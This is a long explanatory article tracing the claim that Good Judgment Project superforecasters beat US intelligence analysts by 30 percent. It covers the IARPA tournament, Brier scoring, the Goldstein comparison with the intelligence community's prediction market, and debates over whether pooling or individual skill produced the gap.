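# The claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30 percent

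## What was reported in 2013 and repeated in Superforecasting

Superforecasters are the most accurate members of a large group of volunteers who took part in a US government forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The best-known claim about them is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30 percent, even though only the analysts could read secret information. The number first appeared on 1 November 2013 in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the volunteers' team, and the journalist Dan Gardner repeated it in *Superforecasting* (2015). The government kept the underlying comparison secret, so people who quoted the number had little to check it against, and their versions soon differed on who had beaten whom.

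### The tournament and its volunteers

The sponsor was IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services. Tetlock and Gardner cite one rough estimate that those services employ twenty thousand analysts. Hardly anyone had measured how accurate the analysts' forecasts were until a disaster prompted it. The blog Biopolitics and Bionews (2016), in page-by-page notes on the book, identifies the disaster as the agencies' mistaken judgment that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

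IARPA's programme was called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Five research teams had to answer the same questions about world affairs and submit their probabilities at 9 a.m. Eastern time every day. Over four years IARPA posed nearly five hundred questions, on topics such as clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea and the price of crude oil. Most forecasts looked between one month and one year ahead. The teams could recruit forecasters from anywhere and combine their answers by any method.

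Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project (GJP). A couple of thousand members of the public signed up in the first year, and more than twenty thousand took part overall. They were not representative of the country. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) gives their average age as forty and reports that 83 percent were men and 57 percent had postgraduate training. GJP randomly assigned participants to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets, and to receive either about an hour of training in probability or none.

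After the first year, GJP put the top 2 percent of its forecasters, sixty people, into five teams of twelve, according to Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting*. These were the first superforecasters, and GJP repeated the selection each year. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts they consulted disagreed flatly about the plan, and that some expected the lucky winners to fall back toward the average. But about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The label still marks only a cut-off in a ranking, since two percent of forecasters will always be in the top two percent, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander remarked in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* in February 2016.

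GJP's official entry in the tournament was a pooled forecast, separate from the superforecasters' own answers. A formula gave extra weight to volunteers with good records, then "extremized" the result by moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 100 percent to offset the caution that averaging produces. "GJP won" and "superforecasters won" are therefore different statements, but the sources for the 30 percent claim switch between them.

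### Markets, polls and the Brier score

Tetlock later said that the analysts' forecasts in the comparison came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community. This was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a play-money market on a classified network, open only to US government intelligence staff. The analysts did not compete as one of the five teams.

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. For example, a share might pay 100 points if a certain government falls by June, and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 80 percent will buy at 70, which pushes the price up. The current price serves as the market's probability. In a prediction poll, each person states a probability instead of trading, and a formula combines the answers.

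The ICPM gave researchers dated, numerical forecasts, which ordinary intelligence work seldom supplies. Analysts usually produce written reports, and the wording may leave the odds vague. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 41 such reports with the ICPM, but had to rely on readers' estimates of the probabilities that the wording implied.

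The tournament's measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it did not). Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening, and therefore a 30 percent chance of not happening, scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A person who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Some accounts count only one of the two squares, which halves the scores on yes-or-no questions but does not change percentage comparisons.

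Tetlock does not say what "30 percent better" means. Kokotajlo infers from GJP's published results that it means a Brier score 30 percent lower. A forecaster who always says 80 percent, and is right 80 percent of the time, scores 0.32. A score 30 percent lower is 0.224, which is roughly what a forecaster gets by always saying 87 percent and being right 87 percent of the time. That is a sizeable gain in accuracy, but the second forecaster is right only about 9 percent more often than the first.

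### The column

Ignatius was writing mainly about surveillance. Edward Snowden had leaked documents on the reach of the National Security Agency, and Ignatius argued that the agency collected far more than anyone could use with good judgment. He used forecasting as evidence, crediting "a participant in the project" with the finding that access to classified intercepts does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In the next sentence, he wrote that the top forecasters, "drawn from universities and elsewhere," had "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" with access to secret data.

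Ignatius did not name a market, scoring rule, document or period, or say how many people or questions the comparison covered. He also wrote that IARPA had launched the Good Judgment Project, but IARPA had launched the tournament, and the project was one of the entrants. The column attributes only one remark to Tetlock by name, that too much information can sometimes overwhelm analysts.

"The average" could mean the average of the analysts' individual scores or the score of their combined forecast. The combined forecast is usually harder to beat. If two analysts give an event chances of 90 and 50 percent and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. Their average forecast, 70 percent, scores 0.18. A volunteer could therefore easily beat the typical analyst and still lose to the analysts as a group. It is unclear from Ignatius's column which meaning his source intended.

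### The book and the Edge class

In the first chapter of the book, Tetlock and Gardner write that GJP "even outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data," but they give no figure there. In the fourth chapter, they write that superforecasters beat the analysts. A passage quoted by Biopolitics and Bionews says these amateurs, working in their spare time, set a standard that "even the professionals have struggled to get over." The book relies on the newspaper for the size of the gap because the detailed result was classified, so it adds no independent support for the figure of 30 percent.

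Tetlock vouched for the direction of the result in an endnote on page 301, which a reader transcribed in *Open Thread May 23* (2016) on the discussion site LessWrong. According to the transcription, Tetlock is "willing to make a big reputational bet" that the superforecasters beat the analysts "in each year in which such comparisons were possible." The same reader added that writing this must be illegal if Tetlock had seen the classified comparisons, and another participant guessed that Tetlock had agreed the wording with a censor. The endnote shows that someone close to the project was very confident, but it gives no scores that outsiders could use to check the claim.

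Tetlock (2015) was more specific in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar held that August for the website Edge. Asked how much better tournaments did than prediction markets, he said GJP had "outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by "25 or 30 percent." He said the market's traders were professional analysts with classified information. He attributed all this to Ignatius and explained, "I can talk about this only because he wrote about it." But Ignatius had not written about a market; Tetlock added that detail, which changes the meaning of the claim more than any other.

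| Version | Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, November 2013 | "The top forecasters" | "The average" for analysts with secret data | About 30 percent |
| Tetlock and Gardner, chapter 1 | GJP | Professional analysts with classified data | None given |
| Endnote, as transcribed in *Open Thread May 23* | Superforecasters | Intelligence analysts, in each year compared | None given |
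| Tetlock, Edge class, August 2015 | GJP | A prediction market of analysts | 25 or 30 percent |

The difference in margin is the least serious of these and could be rounding. The margin is 34.7 percent in the only published comparison, a later IARPA study by Goldstein and colleagues. The difference in who won matters more, because a forecast pooled from a large crowd shows something different from the skill of sixty gifted people, and later papers have often credited the superforecasters with the win. The loser's identity matters too, because a market price reflects how well the market works as well as the traders and their information.

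In the same answer, Tetlock gave a reason to take that last point seriously. He said the superforecasters' margin over the analysts' market was about the same as their margin over GJP's own prediction market, whose volunteer traders, like the superforecasters, had no classified information. The book gives the lead of superforecaster teams over such markets as 15 to 30 percent, in a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*.

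### The larger margins over the control group

Readers often confuse the claim about analysts with another of GJP's results. According to Tetlock and Gardner, GJP beat the tournament's official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. These results are not a comparison with intelligence analysts. Tetlock and colleagues describe the control group as forecasters randomly assigned to work alone and without training, and GJP was compared with the simple average of their forecasts. IARPA had hoped for a lead over that average of 20 percent in the first year, rising to 50 percent in the fourth, and GJP passed the 50 percent target in the first year.

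The control group seems to have been much less accurate than the analysts. If it scored 0.50 on some set of questions, where lower is better, a team 60 percent better would score 0.20. If that team was also 30 percent better than the analysts, the analysts would have scored about 0.29, well ahead of the control group. These scores are invented, and the real margins may not come from the same questions, but the example shows why the larger percentages are not stronger versions of the 30 percent claim.

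The confusion was still common. One participant in the LessWrong thread had believed for years that the control group consisted of the analysts with classified access. The publisher's description at the front of the e-book contains another variant of the claim, that superforecasters predict the future with 60 percent greater accuracy than "regular forecasters."

### How the press retold it

By April 2014 the claim was about a smaller group of forecasters. The Washington Times (2014), following a report on National Public Radio, credited "the top one percent" with 30 percent better accuracy than "those with classified information." The newspaper omitted Ignatius's word "average." It also reported that Jason Matheny, an intelligence official who had helped start the project, said no when asked whether the result would reduce the need for professional analysts. He called the new methods a complement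 to the existing ones.

The book's publicity described the comparison in two ways. In the description on Penguin Random House's *Superforecasting* page, the volunteers beat "the collective judgment" of analysts with classified access, a phrase that fits a market fairly well. In the e-book's description, they outperform "even professional intelligence analysts," which sounds like a contest between individuals. Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel laureate whose work on judgment had influenced Tetlock, made the broadest claim. Zweig's *Can You See the Future?* quotes him as saying the book showed that regular people could improve enough to "beat the professionals at their own game."

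In February 2016, Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex described GJP as averaging the superforecasters' answers, raising the confidence slightly, and doing "30% better than professional CIA analysts working off classified information." Ignatius, however, had written of the whole intelligence community, which includes many agencies besides the CIA, and Tetlock had spoken of a market inside it. Three months later, a participant in *Open Thread May 23* asked what the teams' Brier scores had been and whether the analysts formed a second control group. Those who replied found Ignatius's column but no scores.

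## The official comparison of 2013–14 and the case for the claim

*Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (2015), by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten, is the one detailed comparison that outsiders can cite. It never appeared in a journal. What follows relies on two accounts of it. One is in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research of the studies it could find on forecasters and experts (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022; "technicalities" is a screen name). The other is by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of GJP and sells superforecasters' forecasts.

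### The questions and the scoring

IARPA asked forecasters 161 questions in the third year of ACE, and 139 of them also ran on the ICPM. The data cover August 2013 to May 2014. The comparison needs shared questions because a low Brier score on easy questions may take less skill than a higher score on hard ones. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that Good Judgment does not know which 139 questions were shared. Without that list, people who download GJP's forecasts from the public archive cannot rescore GJP's side of the comparison or check whether the other 22 questions had something in common.

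Goldstein and colleagues measured accuracy by the MMDB, the mean of the mean daily Brier scores. The scorer calculates a Brier score from the probability given for each day a question is open, averages those daily scores for each question, then averages the results across all questions. Suppose a system gives 70 percent for ten days to an event that then happens. Its score is 0.18. On a second question, open for a hundred days, it gives 60 percent for the first half and 90 percent for the second, and that event also happens at the end. The daily scores are 0.32, then 0.02, which average 0.17. The MMDB for the two questions is 0.175. Both questions count equally, although one was open ten times as long. A system scores better if it reaches the right answer early.

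The measure is flawed because it can reward people for stating a probability higher than the one they believe, as technicalities and colleagues point out. Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign within a hundred days. A forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance of it, and that a resignation would come around day 50. If the minister resigns then, the question closes and the first day's forecast makes up a fiftieth of the score. If the minister stays, it makes up only a hundredth. The first day's forecast therefore counts twice as much if the minister resigns, so the forecaster does best by saying about 18 percent that day.

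GJP's poll forecasters were scored by this measure, so they had a reason to shade their answers upward. Traders on the ICPM did not, because their market used the logarithmic market scoring rule, which rewards a trader for moving the price toward the eventual outcome. This difference could have given GJP an advantage unrelated to how much its forecasters knew about the world. The paper says only that this incentive "could have affected" the poll forecasts.

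### How All Surveys Logit worked

Goldstein and colleagues compared the market with several of GJP's methods. The most accurate was All Surveys Logit, a formula that used only GJP's prediction polls, not its markets. It worked in four steps.

1. It took the most recent forecast from each of a selection of poll participants.
2. It gave each person a weight based on past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results.
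3. It combined the weighted forecasts into one.
4. It extremized the result, with a coefficient that GJP had tuned for accuracy.

Such formulas work on the logit, or log-odds, scale. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50 percent and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100 percent. The simplest version averages the forecasters' logits, multiplies the average by a number greater than one, and converts the result back into a probability.

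Suppose three people forecast 60, 70 and 80 percent, and their forecasts get weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 based on their track records. The logits of their forecasts are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and the weighted average is 1.03, which corresponds to 74 percent. Multiplying by a coefficient of 2 (chosen here for illustration) raises the logit to 2.06 and the pooled forecast to 89 percent.

In the Edge class, Tetlock said that extremizing is more justified when the forecasts come from more diverse sources. If each person knows something the others do not, each has reason to be cautious alone, but their combined evidence may support a more confident forecast. The adjustment can still make the score worse. If the event happens, moving from 74 to 89 percent cuts the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.03. If it does not, the score rises from 1.09 to 1.57. The change improves the average score only if events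 of this kind happen more than about 81 percent of the time. Tetlock said GJP estimated such adjustments from earlier data.

### The scores

technicalities and colleagues report scores of about 0.23 for the ICPM and 0.15 for All Surveys Logit. They describe the other two results in words.

| System | How it arrived at a probability | MMDB (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GJP's best pool, All Surveys Logit | Weighted and extremized poll | About 0.15 |
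| GJP's own prediction market | Price set by volunteer traders | About as good as the ICPM |
| ICPM | Price set by intelligence staff | About 0.23 |
| GJP's simple average | Unweighted average of forecasts | Notably worse than the ICPM |

The two men who run Arb later wrote in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the Washington think tank IFP, that "a fair comparison" gave the amateurs a 10 percent advantage, too small to rule out chance. That figure probably belongs in the second row, but they do not say which systems they mean. If they mean the two markets, GJP's market scored about 0.21.

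GJP's volunteers beat the analysts' market by a wide margin, roughly matched it, or lost to it, depending on how GJP combined the volunteers' forecasts. The claim's 30 percent figure describes only the best of these three results.

### What 34.7 percent means

The difference between 0.23 and 0.15 is 0.08, which is 34.8 percent of 0.23. The reported figure of 34.7 percent presumably comes from scores with more decimal places. A score rounded to 0.23 could be anything from 0.225 to 0.235, and one rounded to 0.15 anything from 0.145 to 0.155, so the rounded scores alone show only that the gap was between 31 and 38 percent. The choice of baseline matters even more, since the ICPM's score was 53 percent worse than that of GJP's pool when the pool's score is the baseline.

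A Brier score is built from squared errors, which makes differences look larger than they do on the original scale of probabilities. Taking the square root gives the size of a typical error. If GJP's score was 65.3 percent of the market's, its typical error was about 81 percent of the market's, a reduction of 19 percent. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.23 corresponds to a typical miss of 34 percentage points, and a score of 0.15 to one of 27 points.

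GJP's 35 percent lower Brier score does not mean that its pool was right 35 percent more often. In Kokotajlo's translation of Brier scores into hit rates, a score of 0.23 corresponds to a forecaster who is right 87 percent of the time, and 0.15 to one who is right 92 percent of the time, or about 6 percent more often. A government trying to avoid surprises may find it more useful to compare how often the two are wrong, which is 13 times in a hundred for the first and 8 for the second.

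### A formula chosen after the fact

Goldstein and colleagues chose All Surveys Logit because it had proved to be GJP's most accurate method on these questions. Misha Yagudin and his co-authors object in their review that this raises a problem of multiple comparisons. In the discussion below the review, Yagudin put the number of formulas at twenty. If twenty formulas are equally good and differ only by luck, the one that finishes first will look better than it really is. The ICPM did not have this advantage, because its forecasts were not picked from twenty formulas.

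The paper's reply is that several other GJP methods came within 2 percent of the winner. This is a good but limited answer. A method that scored 2 percent worse than the winner would still have beaten the ICPM by about 33 percent, so picking the best method from that group added little to the gap.

The reply does not address luck that the formulas had in common. They all drew on forecasts from GJP's volunteers, so a few lucky forecasts by the volunteers would have improved many of the formulas at once. Over 139 questions, a gap of 0.08 adds up to about 11 Brier points. A system that keeps an event at 5 percent until the question closes loses 1.8 points if the event happens. Six such misses by the market, on questions that GJP's pool got almost exactly right, would account for nearly the whole difference. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but only scores for the individual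 questions could show whether GJP's lead was broad or came from a handful of them.

### Whether Ignatius had seen these results

The finished Goldstein study can't be the source of the 30 percent in Ignatius's column, though many people treat the study as the source. The column appeared on 1 November 2013, and the study's data run to 9 May 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that fewer than 20 percent of the 139 questions (at most 27) had closed and received scores when the column came out.

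The mistake is easy to make, because later writers cite the sources almost interchangeably. Yagudin at first suggested that a draft might have been in circulation, until a commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out the dates. Yagudin also noted that Good Judgment's own website cited the study straight after Ignatius's figure. Scholarly papers can add to the confusion. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) states that ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the ICPM's, but its only citation for this is the opening chapter of *Superforecasting*, which gives no figure.

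Ignatius may have heard about early results from the third year. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a policy paper on government forecasting, commented under Arb's review that someone had leaked information about ACE to Ignatius, and that the intelligence community never denied the claim. That fits Tetlock's remark that Ignatius had relied on "classified sources." A leak would explain how Ignatius got the number, but Ruhl did not say which year's results leaked. Early third-year results would have been weak evidence for the claim, since they would have covered three months and mostly questions that closed quickly.

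The second year is the other candidate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler raise it as a possibility, since superforecasters had worked on more than a hundred questions that year, but they add, "We simply don't know." Some evidence supports it. The ICPM had been running since 2010, so a comparison was possible. A 2016 prize essay from the U.S. Naval Institute says the ACE teams did not know at first that they were also competing against analysts with classified access. This suggests that IARPA was making the comparison early on, although the essay relies on Ignatius and on Tetlock and Gardner. Tetlock's endnote also refers to "each year" in which comparisons were possible, as if there had been more than one.

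The best clue is an article that members of GJP wrote for *The Economist* in the same month as the column. According to an excerpt in The Living Library's *The Good Judgment Project*, teams of superforecasters "beat two prediction markets by 20-35%." GJP first formed those teams for its second year, and the third had barely begun when the article appeared, so the figures must come largely from the second. The range includes Ignatius's number, and his phrase "the top forecasters" fits the superforecasters. But the excerpt does not name the two markets, and both may have been GJP's own.

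Second-year data therefore seem the more likely source, though the evidence isn't conclusive. If Ignatius was reporting on the second year, GJP beat the analysts by similar margins in two separate years, which is unlikely to be luck. If he had early third-year results, the 30 percent and 34.7 percent figures are partly the same finding. Only the third-year result has a known scoring rule and number of questions, so it has to be the main evidence for the claim.

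### Good Judgment's case

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler begin their defence by giving up the popular version of the claim. They write that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and they admit that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They defend the narrower claim that GJP's best methods were 34.7 percent more accurate than the ICPM. They have a commercial interest in that claim, but IARPA made the measurement, and it had helped to launch the ICPM as well as paying for GJP.

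There is strong support for the claim in this form. Both sides forecast the same questions, so GJP did not win by answering easier ones. The questions also had definite outcomes, which left little room for either side to explain away a bad forecast afterwards. Neither rounding nor choosing a different one of the top few formulas would eliminate the gap. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also say that GJP was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than the four other research teams in ACE, which makes a win against the market plausible too.

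GJP's volunteers also won without official access to secret information. If such information had been decisive on these questions, the market should have had an advantage that combining the volunteers' opinions could not easily overcome. The ICPM was a respectable opponent by the intelligence community's own standards, and Samotin and colleagues note that its forecasts had proved more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports.

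Good Judgment also has an indirect argument about superforecasters in particular. The winning pool mixed them with ordinary volunteers, and they had no prediction market of their own until ACE's fourth year. The company's chief data scientist at the time compared that market with All Surveys Logit on the same questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. If All Surveys Logit beat the ICPM in the third year and the superforecasters' market was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit in the fourth, that market would probably have beaten the ICPM as well. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines results from two different years, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two methods were equally accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler themselves call it "the closest we can come" with the data now available.

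## Whether superforecasters or the pooling method produced the gap

The forecast that beat the analysts' market came from a formula that pooled the forecasts of thousands of volunteers, only some of whom were superforecasters. So it is unclear how much of the gap was due to superforecasters, and how much would have remained if someone had pooled the analysts' own opinions in a similar way. People close to GJP have repeatedly given the superforecasters all the credit in print. Experiments inside the tournament offer better evidence on both questions.

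### The 2022 correction

Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2017, citing the Goldstein study, that superforecasters had beaten American analysts "by roughly 30%" on the same questions. Their university's news site, Penn Today, repeated the claim in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, which credited the superforecasters' "combined forecasts." Karvetski raised the figure to "over 30%" in *Superforecasters*, a 2021 white paper for Good Judgment Inc.

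Arb's review at first gave this version. On 7 March 2022, the day after the review appeared, Tim Oliver objected in the comments that All Surveys Logit had used forecasts from thousands of regular volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin replied by quoting the sentence from Mellers and colleagues, and argued that the people who coined the term knew best what it covered. He added that a formula built to favour people with good records must perform at least as well as superforecasters. Oliver asked whether he had checked with Good Judgment.

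Arb then emailed the company. On 14 March Yagudin reported that a representative had confirmed Oliver's point that the study contained no pool of only superforecasters. Yagudin called the earlier citations misleading and wrote that Arb knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the ICPM. The review by technicalities and colleagues now credits GJP's "best-performing aggregation method" instead.

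*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues including Mellers and Tetlock, still cites the Goldstein study, despite the correction, as evidence that "elite forecasters," its term for superforecasters, were more accurate than analysts with classified information. Good Judgment has become more careful. Its track-record page, in a March 2026 copy on the reference site Longterm Wiki, credits Good Judgment as a whole with the lead of over 30 percent. But in its own summary of that page, Longterm Wiki says that superforecasters outperform "CIA analysts."

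Oliver's point removes the direct evidence about superforecasters, but it does not show that they contributed little to the winning pool. A few people can dominate a weighted average. In the formula GJP used for its ordinary teams a year later, the most accurate forecaster had about sixteen times the weight of the median one. Atanasov and colleagues also put the number of superforecasters in the third year at 126, more than a few dozen. If each had carried ten times the weight of an ordinary volunteer, to pick an arbitrary number, together they would have had as much influence as 1,260 ordinary volunteers. The true factor could be higher or lower.

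### Arb's argument about pooling

technicalities and colleagues argue that much of the gap would exist whoever the forecasters were, because a tuned poll was competing against a market. Their reasoning has two steps. GJP's own market and the ICPM were the same kind of system with different people in them, and they were about equally accurate. This suggests that volunteers and analysts forecast about equally well when both have to trade. GJP's market and All Surveys Logit, on the other hand, used more or less the same pool of volunteers, and the poll was far more accurate. If the formula made that difference, it should also have improved the analysts' forecasts, and an analysts' poll might have closed the gap.

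Later figures allow a rough estimate of how much each step contributed to the gap. Atanasov and colleagues report that GJP's third-year market of the same type as the ICPM scored 0.211. That score covers 147 questions, not the 139 shared with the ICPM, so the comparison is imperfect. Changing the people while keeping the same type of market accounts for about 0.02 of the gap (from 0.23 to 0.211). Moving from GJP's market to the pool accounts for the other 0.06, or three quarters (from 0.211 to 0.15).

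Tetlock remarked that GJP beat the analysts' market by the same margin as superforecasters beat GJP's market. This supports the first step, because if the winners beat both markets by the same margin, the markets were about equally good. But the remark suggests a different reading of the second step, since Tetlock compared GJP's market with superforecasters, not with a formula.

The second step is also the weakest part of Arb's argument, because the two groups of volunteers were not equally skilled. GJP promoted the top 2 percent of its traders as well as the top 2 percent of its poll forecasters, and in the third year it put all the superforecasters into polling teams, including 21 from the previous year's market. GJP's market had therefore lost its best traders, while All Surveys Logit could draw on their forecasts, so some of that 0.06 must reflect talent. When Oliver pressed him, Yagudin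 claimed only that the pooling method was "likely partly" responsible and said that the existing research could not settle much more.

Arb also suspected that the ICPM suffered from low trading volume. In a thin market, a price can stay wrong because nobody comes along to correct it. GJP tested the effect of market design in its third year by randomly assigning about 1,300 people to two markets. In one, a continuous double auction, people could trade only with each other. In the other, an automated market maker always quoted a price:

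price of "yes" = 100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of shares traded on "yes" and "no," and *b* controls how far each trade moves the price. GJP set *b* at 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares on a new question moved the price from 50 to about 60. The automated market scored 0.211 and the auction 0.245. The auction tended to do worst on questions with few traders.

The ICPM used the automated design, which works better when trading volume is low. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* says the ICPM had thousands of participants, several hundred of them regular. GJP's automated market began with 679. The ICPM may still have had few traders on particular questions, but its overall size gives little reason to think it was much thinner than GJP's market.

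### Experiments on markets and polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, published in 2017 by Pavel Atanasov and other members of GJP, is the cleanest test of polls against markets. Over two seasons, they randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market, to polls they answered alone, or to polls they answered in teams. The participants forecast 261 events. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally able, and Atanasov told Penn Today that the analysis excluded superforecasters.

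In both seasons, the market was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls overtook it only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the pooled probabilities. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long questions. So with a good formula, and no superforecasters, ordinary volunteers beat ordinary traders, as expected if Arb's argument is right. But the market in this experiment was a double auction, which later proved to be the less accurate market design. Team members could also discuss the questions with up to fourteen teammates, so the formula does not explain all of the polls' lead.

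Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, came closer to isolating the effect of the method by taking prices and probabilities from the same people. In the third year, 535 volunteers in GJP's double auction had to estimate an event's probability whenever they placed an order. The researchers pooled these estimates and compared the result with the market price on 113 yes-or-no questions.

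| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20 percent only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, then extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The full formula improved on the simple average by 26 percent, so careful pooling makes a poll much more accurate. Its lead over the market was much smaller, about 7 percent when calculated from the scores or 12 percent according to the paper's text, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If polling the ICPM's traders had improved their score by 7 percent, from 0.23 to about 0.21, more than three quarters of the gap would have remained. With a 12 percent improvement, about two thirds would have remained.

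This result probably understates what a poll of analysts could have achieved. The volunteers saw the market price before they stated a probability, which may have pulled their answers toward it. They also worked alone, and GJP did not reward them for stating their beliefs accurately. Even so, Dana and colleagues found that an average of the market price and the pooled beliefs was significantly more accurate than the price alone. The traders knew things that the price did not reflect, and the same could have been true of the analysts.

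### The fourth-year superforecaster market

By the fourth year GJP had enough superforecasters to put some in a market and the rest in polling teams. Atanasov and colleagues compared both groups with ordinary volunteers on 136 questions. The poll scores below use GJP's full pooling formula.

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
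| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Who was forecasting mattered more than how GJP combined the forecasts. Across polls and markets, superforecasters had scores about 21 percent lower (better) than ordinary volunteers. Polls beat markets by 6 percent among ordinary volunteers and by 10 percent among superforecasters, but the overall difference could have been due to chance.

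In the fourth year, a simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts, with no weighting or extremizing, scored 0.166, well ahead of the 0.203 that ordinary teams achieved with the full formula. The researchers also tried ten combinations of two superforecaster teams, each with 24 to 28 people in total, and all ten beat the ordinary teams' full pool. These results don't support Tetlock's statement in the Edge class that extremizing could make the mass of forecasters "almost as good as the superforecasters."

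A breakdown of the Brier score helps to explain why:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone. Calibration error is low if, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Discrimination is high if the forecasts clearly separate the events that happen from those that don't. For superforecaster polls the sum was 0.61 + 0.009 − 0.44, or about 0.18, and for ordinary polls it was 0.61 + 0.008 − 0.37, or about 0.25. (These scores are higher than those in the table because they give no credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers.) The superforecasters' whole advantage came from discrimination. Extremizing makes a forecast more confident, but it adds no knowledge of which events will happen. Weighting by track record can bring more of that knowledge into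 the pooled forecast, because it gives more influence to the people who have it.

The comparison of superforecasters with ordinary volunteers was not a randomized experiment. Superforecasters had all had at least one season of practice, while 62 percent of the ordinary volunteers were new that year. Superforecasters were also unusually committed. On average, they answered more than 70 percent of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. GJP also did not divide the superforecasters randomly between the two systems. Of the 107 who were already superforecasters in the third year, 85 chose to stay in polls, which may have given the polls a small advantage.

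Karvetski found a similar pattern on 108 questions that Good Judgment put to both superforecasters and the public over six years after the tournament. The superforecasters' pooled forecasts scored 0.146 and the public's scored 0.195, a difference of 25 percent. The comparison used only days on which both groups had made forecasts on the same question. Differences in effort could again explain part of the result, since members of the public answered fewer than three questions on average.

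These results matter because Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler combine a third-year result with a fourth-year one to argue indirectly that superforecasters would have beaten the ICPM. The two years had different questions, and a method's lead over a market can change with the questions. The fourth-year test could also have missed a real difference between the superforecasters' market and All Surveys Logit. The superforecasters' polls scored 10 percent lower than their market that year, and that difference was not significant either. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that relative scores would have had to shift by 25 percent for the market to be significantly ahead.

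The fourth-year scores also allow a comparison that doesn't use All Surveys Logit. The superforecasters' market scored 20 percent lower than GJP's ordinary market, and their polls scored 27 percent lower. If the ordinary market was about as good as the ICPM, as it had been the year before, superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market by roughly the same percentages. This estimate is rough because it also combines two years with different questions, but it suggests that superforecasters would probably have won, and would have kept most of their lead even if they had to trade.

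None of this involved a large real-money market, and Tetlock conceded at Edge that the tournament had not shown that superforecasters could reliably beat one. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* has since compared its superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money market, on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters' average daily score was 0.135, 15 percent lower than Polymarket's 0.159, and lower scores are better. The company ran the test itself, and the test covers a single narrow subject.

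### Pay and scoring incentives

Oliver suggested that the gift cards GJP gave its volunteers might explain the whole gap. He cited the first-year amount, $150. From the second year on, anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received $250, and returning volunteers received another $100. ICPM traders played for points. But GJP also paid its market traders, who did only about as well as the ICPM, so pay cannot easily explain why All Surveys Logit beat both markets. Pay may still have helped GJP's volunteers in general, and if it did, an unpaid GJP market might have done worse than the analysts.

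GJP did not pay anyone more for being accurate. Tetlock said superforecasters were paid the same as people who were "just bumps on a log," and that volunteers competed for reputation and status. The best forecasters could appear on a public leaderboard, and superforecasters could attend workshops with travel expenses paid.

It is harder to dismiss the scoring rule, which gave poll forecasters but not ICPM traders a reason to report higher probabilities than they believed. In the earlier example of a minister who might resign around day 50, saying 18 percent instead of 10 until then improves the expected score by only about 4 percent. If the resignation would come around day 10, the best answer rises to 53 percent and the improvement to about 42 percent. The advantage could therefore have been large on some questions, but only if forecasters noticed the incentive and could guess that an event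 would come early if it came at all.

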